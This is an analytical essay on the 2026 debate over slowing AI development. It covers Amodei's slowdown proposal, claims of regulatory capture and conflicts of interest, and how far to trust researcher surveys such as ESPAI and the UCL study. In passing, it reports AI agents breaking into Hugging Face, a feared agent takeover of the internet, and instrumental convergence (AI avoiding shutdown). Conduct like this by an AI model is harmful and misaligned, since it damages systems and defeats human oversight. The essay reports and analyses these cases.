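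Amodei wrote in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) that in January he had considered a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. He said he changed his mind because of the break-in at Hugging Face and how much AI was speeding up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought researchers now had models worth studying during a slowdown, which they had not had in 2023.

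The timing also fits a self-interested explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei did not delay the sale. After Anthropic announced in November that it would slow some of its own work, its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. This suggests that investors did not expect the announcement to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The measures were also modest. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for instance, is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

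Other parts of Amodei's programme fit poorly with the capture theory. A company seeking protection would probably want one national law to replace stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it obeys that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted Amodei rejecting both. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Rich companies have particular reason to oppose liability because they have more to lose in court. However, different laws in every state add fixed costs, which could still put medium-sized rivals at a disadvantage.

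The largest companies disagree about whether to slow AI development. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, described a growing rift in the industry. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, opposed a slowdown and wanted developers to move as fast as they could. Amodei wrote that only six months before his post, most of the industry had been trying to stop states from regulating AI at all, with no federal rules to replace theirs. That is hard to explain if extinction warnings were mainly a way for large companies to obtain regulation.

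### Who has an interest in being believed?

In autumn 2023, Ng said in an interview that large companies were spreading fear of extinction so that they would not have to compete with open source. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture regulation of the industry. Hassabis told CNBC that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He thought discussion of rules for very capable AI should start before it arrived.

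Hassabis's denial proves little, since he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Hinton's reply is stronger because he gave up a position at Google before issuing his warnings. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but companies could still have been making use of sincere people. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegally while the shops were closed.

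Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, added that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. The record supports the second point. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, long before he founded Anthropic. So they probably did not make up their fears to protect these businesses. They could still unknowingly prefer the safety rules that suit their companies.

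The critics have interests as well. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he accused its competitors of trying to suppress open models, and Meta was then the best-known large company publishing them. He now chairs AMI Labs, which is building world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The company benefits if investors believe that language models are a dead end, but it might also benefit from a slowdown that gave it time to catch up with language models, so his opposition to a slowdown does not simply follow from his new business interests.

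Ng sells AI courses through DeepLearning.AI and runs AI Fund, which builds start-ups, so he loses financially when students avoid the field or when rules burden small companies. He also joined Amazon's board in 2024. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the board seat gives him an opposing interest in the success of a large AI company.

None of this shows that anyone is wrong. People who distrust Amodei also disagree about policy. Ng wants to keep governments from regulating the underlying technology, whereas Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants the government to have more power over Amodei's company. Amodei compared the outside evaluators he is inviting into Anthropic to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish the banks.

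## What do surveys show about researchers' support for slowing AI?

The newest survey suggests that most AI researchers may now want slower development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that concern about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

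If that majority is representative, LeCun and Ng are now outnumbered in their own profession. But the headline figure leaves out who ran the survey, how they chose the researchers, how many answered and what the exact question was. A survey of everyone who publishes at a large conference would probably give very different results from a survey of people who attend AI safety workshops, though both would count as surveys of AI researchers.

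The figure also combines support for slowing AI with support for stopping it. Amodei, who wants to slow frontier development but calls stopping it undesirable, would count towards the same majority as someone who wants a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. If most of the researchers in the November survey agree, their answers support something like the 2026 slowdown call and not a halt.

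### Researchers were divided in 2023

The best earlier evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 each. Responses came from 2,778 people, about 15 per cent of those with working email addresses.

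One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

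About 38 per cent of researchers preferred faster progress, about 35 per cent preferred slower progress, and 27 per cent liked the current speed. The most popular single answer was "somewhat slower". Opponents of slowing AI could truthfully report that about 65 per cent did not prefer slower progress, and supporters that about 62 per cent did not prefer faster progress, because both figures include the researchers who liked the current speed.

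These answers don't measure support for the pause letter. Respondents had to assume that every project would change speed together, so they could ignore the problem Ng and Hinton had both raised, that competitors would carry on. A researcher could want slower progress under that assumption and still oppose an actual pause. Most of those who wanted slower progress wanted it only somewhat slower, which governments might achieve without a pause by requiring more safety tests.

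A researcher could also support the pause letter and want faster progress overall, because the proposed pause did not cover most AI research, including most medical work.

In 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories of the letter to ask why they had signed. None of those they interviewed was strongly confident that a pause was realistic. Many worried about how fast AI companies were racing one another, and relatively few thought AI was about to threaten humanity's existence. Many of the signatories therefore already agreed with Ng's objection that laboratories would not stop voluntarily.

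### Many saw a serious risk without wanting slower progress

ESPAI also asked how likely it was that AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

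AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about the next 100 years, the same period Ng used in his Senate statement two months later. Their median estimate was also 5 per cent, which is 500,000 times Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. But even if extinction accounted for only a hundredth of the 5 per cent, its probability would still be 5,000 times Ng's estimate.

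Yet only about a third of respondents wanted slower progress, partly because many also expected AI to do a lot of good. In ESPAI, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from AI able to outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Some researchers may also doubt, as LeCun does, that slower progress would make AI safer. The Decoder reported that 70 per cent of ESPAI respondents thought research into reducing AI's risks should have higher priority. That is twice the share who wanted slower progress. Ng had recommended giving such research higher priority instead of pausing AI.

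The risk estimates are rough, however, because they depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median doubled to 10 per cent, even though one cause of a disaster cannot be more likely than all its causes combined. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture, which is the bias Ng had warned about.

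The forecasts were even less stable. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. The 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The 5 per cent is better treated as evidence that many researchers do not consider the danger negligible than as a measurement of it.

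### Other studies asked about worries, not speed

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had posted AI papers online in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They avoided asking for predictions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they criticised ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters and for coming from an organisation focused on existential risk.

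They asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents said no and 29 per cent said yes, which leaves about three in ten who took neither side. Opinion was again divided, but the result is hard to compare with ESPAI's because someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow it down.

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk came up in 3.4 per cent of answers, compared with 10.6 per cent for deliberate malicious use and 8.8 per cent for misinformation. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered, "Our survey suggests not".

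The question allowed only one main worry, so the answers do not show that researchers are unconcerned about existential risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might still name misinformation, which is already happening. Only 7.1 per cent named jobs and 4.5 per cent named bias, but that does not mean researchers are unconcerned about those either. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, which is closely related to existential risk.

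The result shows that extinction is not the first thing most researchers think of. This fits the complaint from Bender and others that public debate gives extinction too much space. Only 1.6 per cent of answers mentioned the speed of development, and 1 per cent expressed the opposite worry, that progress might stall.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). The same group was much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people both worry about advanced AI and want it developed quickly, or at least that both attitudes come from taking the prospect of AGI seriously.

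In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, more than three-quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control.

The least worried participants tended to know the least about safety research. Only 21 per cent of all participants had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Field concluded that clearer explanations of the basic concepts would help. But people who find the worry implausible may choose not to read about it, in which case explaining the concepts might not change their minds.

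Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Amodei gave the same concern as one of his main reasons for proposing a slowdown a year later, so he did not invent it to suit his company. But 25 prominent people are too few to estimate what percentage of the whole field shares the concern, and naming a risk doesn't show how a researcher would deal with it.

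Academics in these interviews were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use. If they are right, academics will see less and less of the technology they are judging, and most of the people who do see it will work for the companies selling it. The UCL sample was 77 per cent university and research staff, so it may be a poor guide to opinion inside the companies.

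### Most of the people invited did not answer

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent. That rate counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4 per cent of those invited. ESPAI's response rate was higher, at 15 per cent, but still low enough to allow large errors.

Suppose 15 per cent of the people invited to a survey answer it, and 35 per cent of them want slower progress. If only 25 per cent of the silent group want it, the true share is:

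0.15 × 35% + 0.85 × 25% = 26.5%

If 45 per cent of the people who did not respond want slower progress, the true share is 43.5 per cent. Readers cannot tell from the answers which figure is closer to the truth, and inviting more people would not help if the same kinds of people kept declining. For slower progress to have majority support overall in this example, about 53 per cent of non-respondents would have to want it, a much higher share than among the people who answered.

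ESPAI may have missed sceptics in particular. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that he declined because of how the survey framed its questions. If many others did the same, ESPAI probably overstates fear of extinction and may also overstate support for slower progress. AI Impacts tried to reduce this problem by saying little about the survey's contents in its invitation, but it had run two similar surveys before, so some people would have known what to expect.

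Self-selection can have a very large effect, though one case does not show how common it was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of ESPAI's extinction question to people attending a discussion at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the ESPAI researchers' median. The study attributed the gap partly to who chose to attend, but the wording also differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart.

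### Did researchers change their minds after 2023?

The gap between ESPAI's 35 per cent and the "more than half" of November 2026 is not enough to conclude that support for slowing AI has risen by at least 15 percentage points. ESPAI asked about AI progress in general, while the 2026 result concerns frontier development, which a researcher might want to slow while speeding up everything else. A change in who answered could also produce a 15-point difference without any change in opinion.

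Support for slowing AI could have grown without any researchers changing their minds. In 2023, 27 per cent of ESPAI respondents said the speed at that time was best. AI has since developed faster, so those respondents might now want to slow it back to its 2023 speed. Together with the 35 per cent who already wanted slower progress, they would make up about 62 per cent.

Some researchers have probably also changed their minds. Their views can shift quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Since then, researchers have seen agents break into Hugging Face and the heads of leading companies ask for slower development. Support for slowing AI has therefore likely grown, but these two surveys cannot show by how much.

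The American public is less divided than the researchers were in 2023. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that recruits its survey panel from randomly chosen households. Of those polled, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. This does not show that the public is now more cautious than researchers, because the poll asked whether AI is moving too fast, while ESPAI had asked for the ideal speed three years earlier.

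### Who can claim to speak for the field?

In May 2023, LeCun wrote that the most common reaction of AI researchers to prophecies of doom was "face palming". ESPAI gives this claim little support. Five months later, half of those who answered its main extinction question put the probability at 5 per cent or more. Even if many sceptics declined to take part, a lot of researchers took the risk seriously.

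Some supporters of slowing AI have also exaggerated. In 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct from their inability to control AI. They were citing the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind this claim.

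Lists of signatures don't show what share of researchers support slowing AI either, because nobody counts the people who saw a statement and chose not to sign. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did not necessarily want to slow AI immediately, since the statement called for the tools to do so. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

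LeCun's technical doubts had more support. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But 77 per cent put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The survey came out in 2025, before the advances and break-ins of 2026, and some respondents may since have changed their minds about scaling.

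LeCun and Ng could fairly say that in 2023 many of their colleagues did not want AI to slow down and very few wanted it to go much slower, but not that their colleagues thought the danger was imaginary. Supporters of a slowdown can now point to a reported majority, but they can't fairly call it a majority for a pause without showing how many of those researchers chose stopping.
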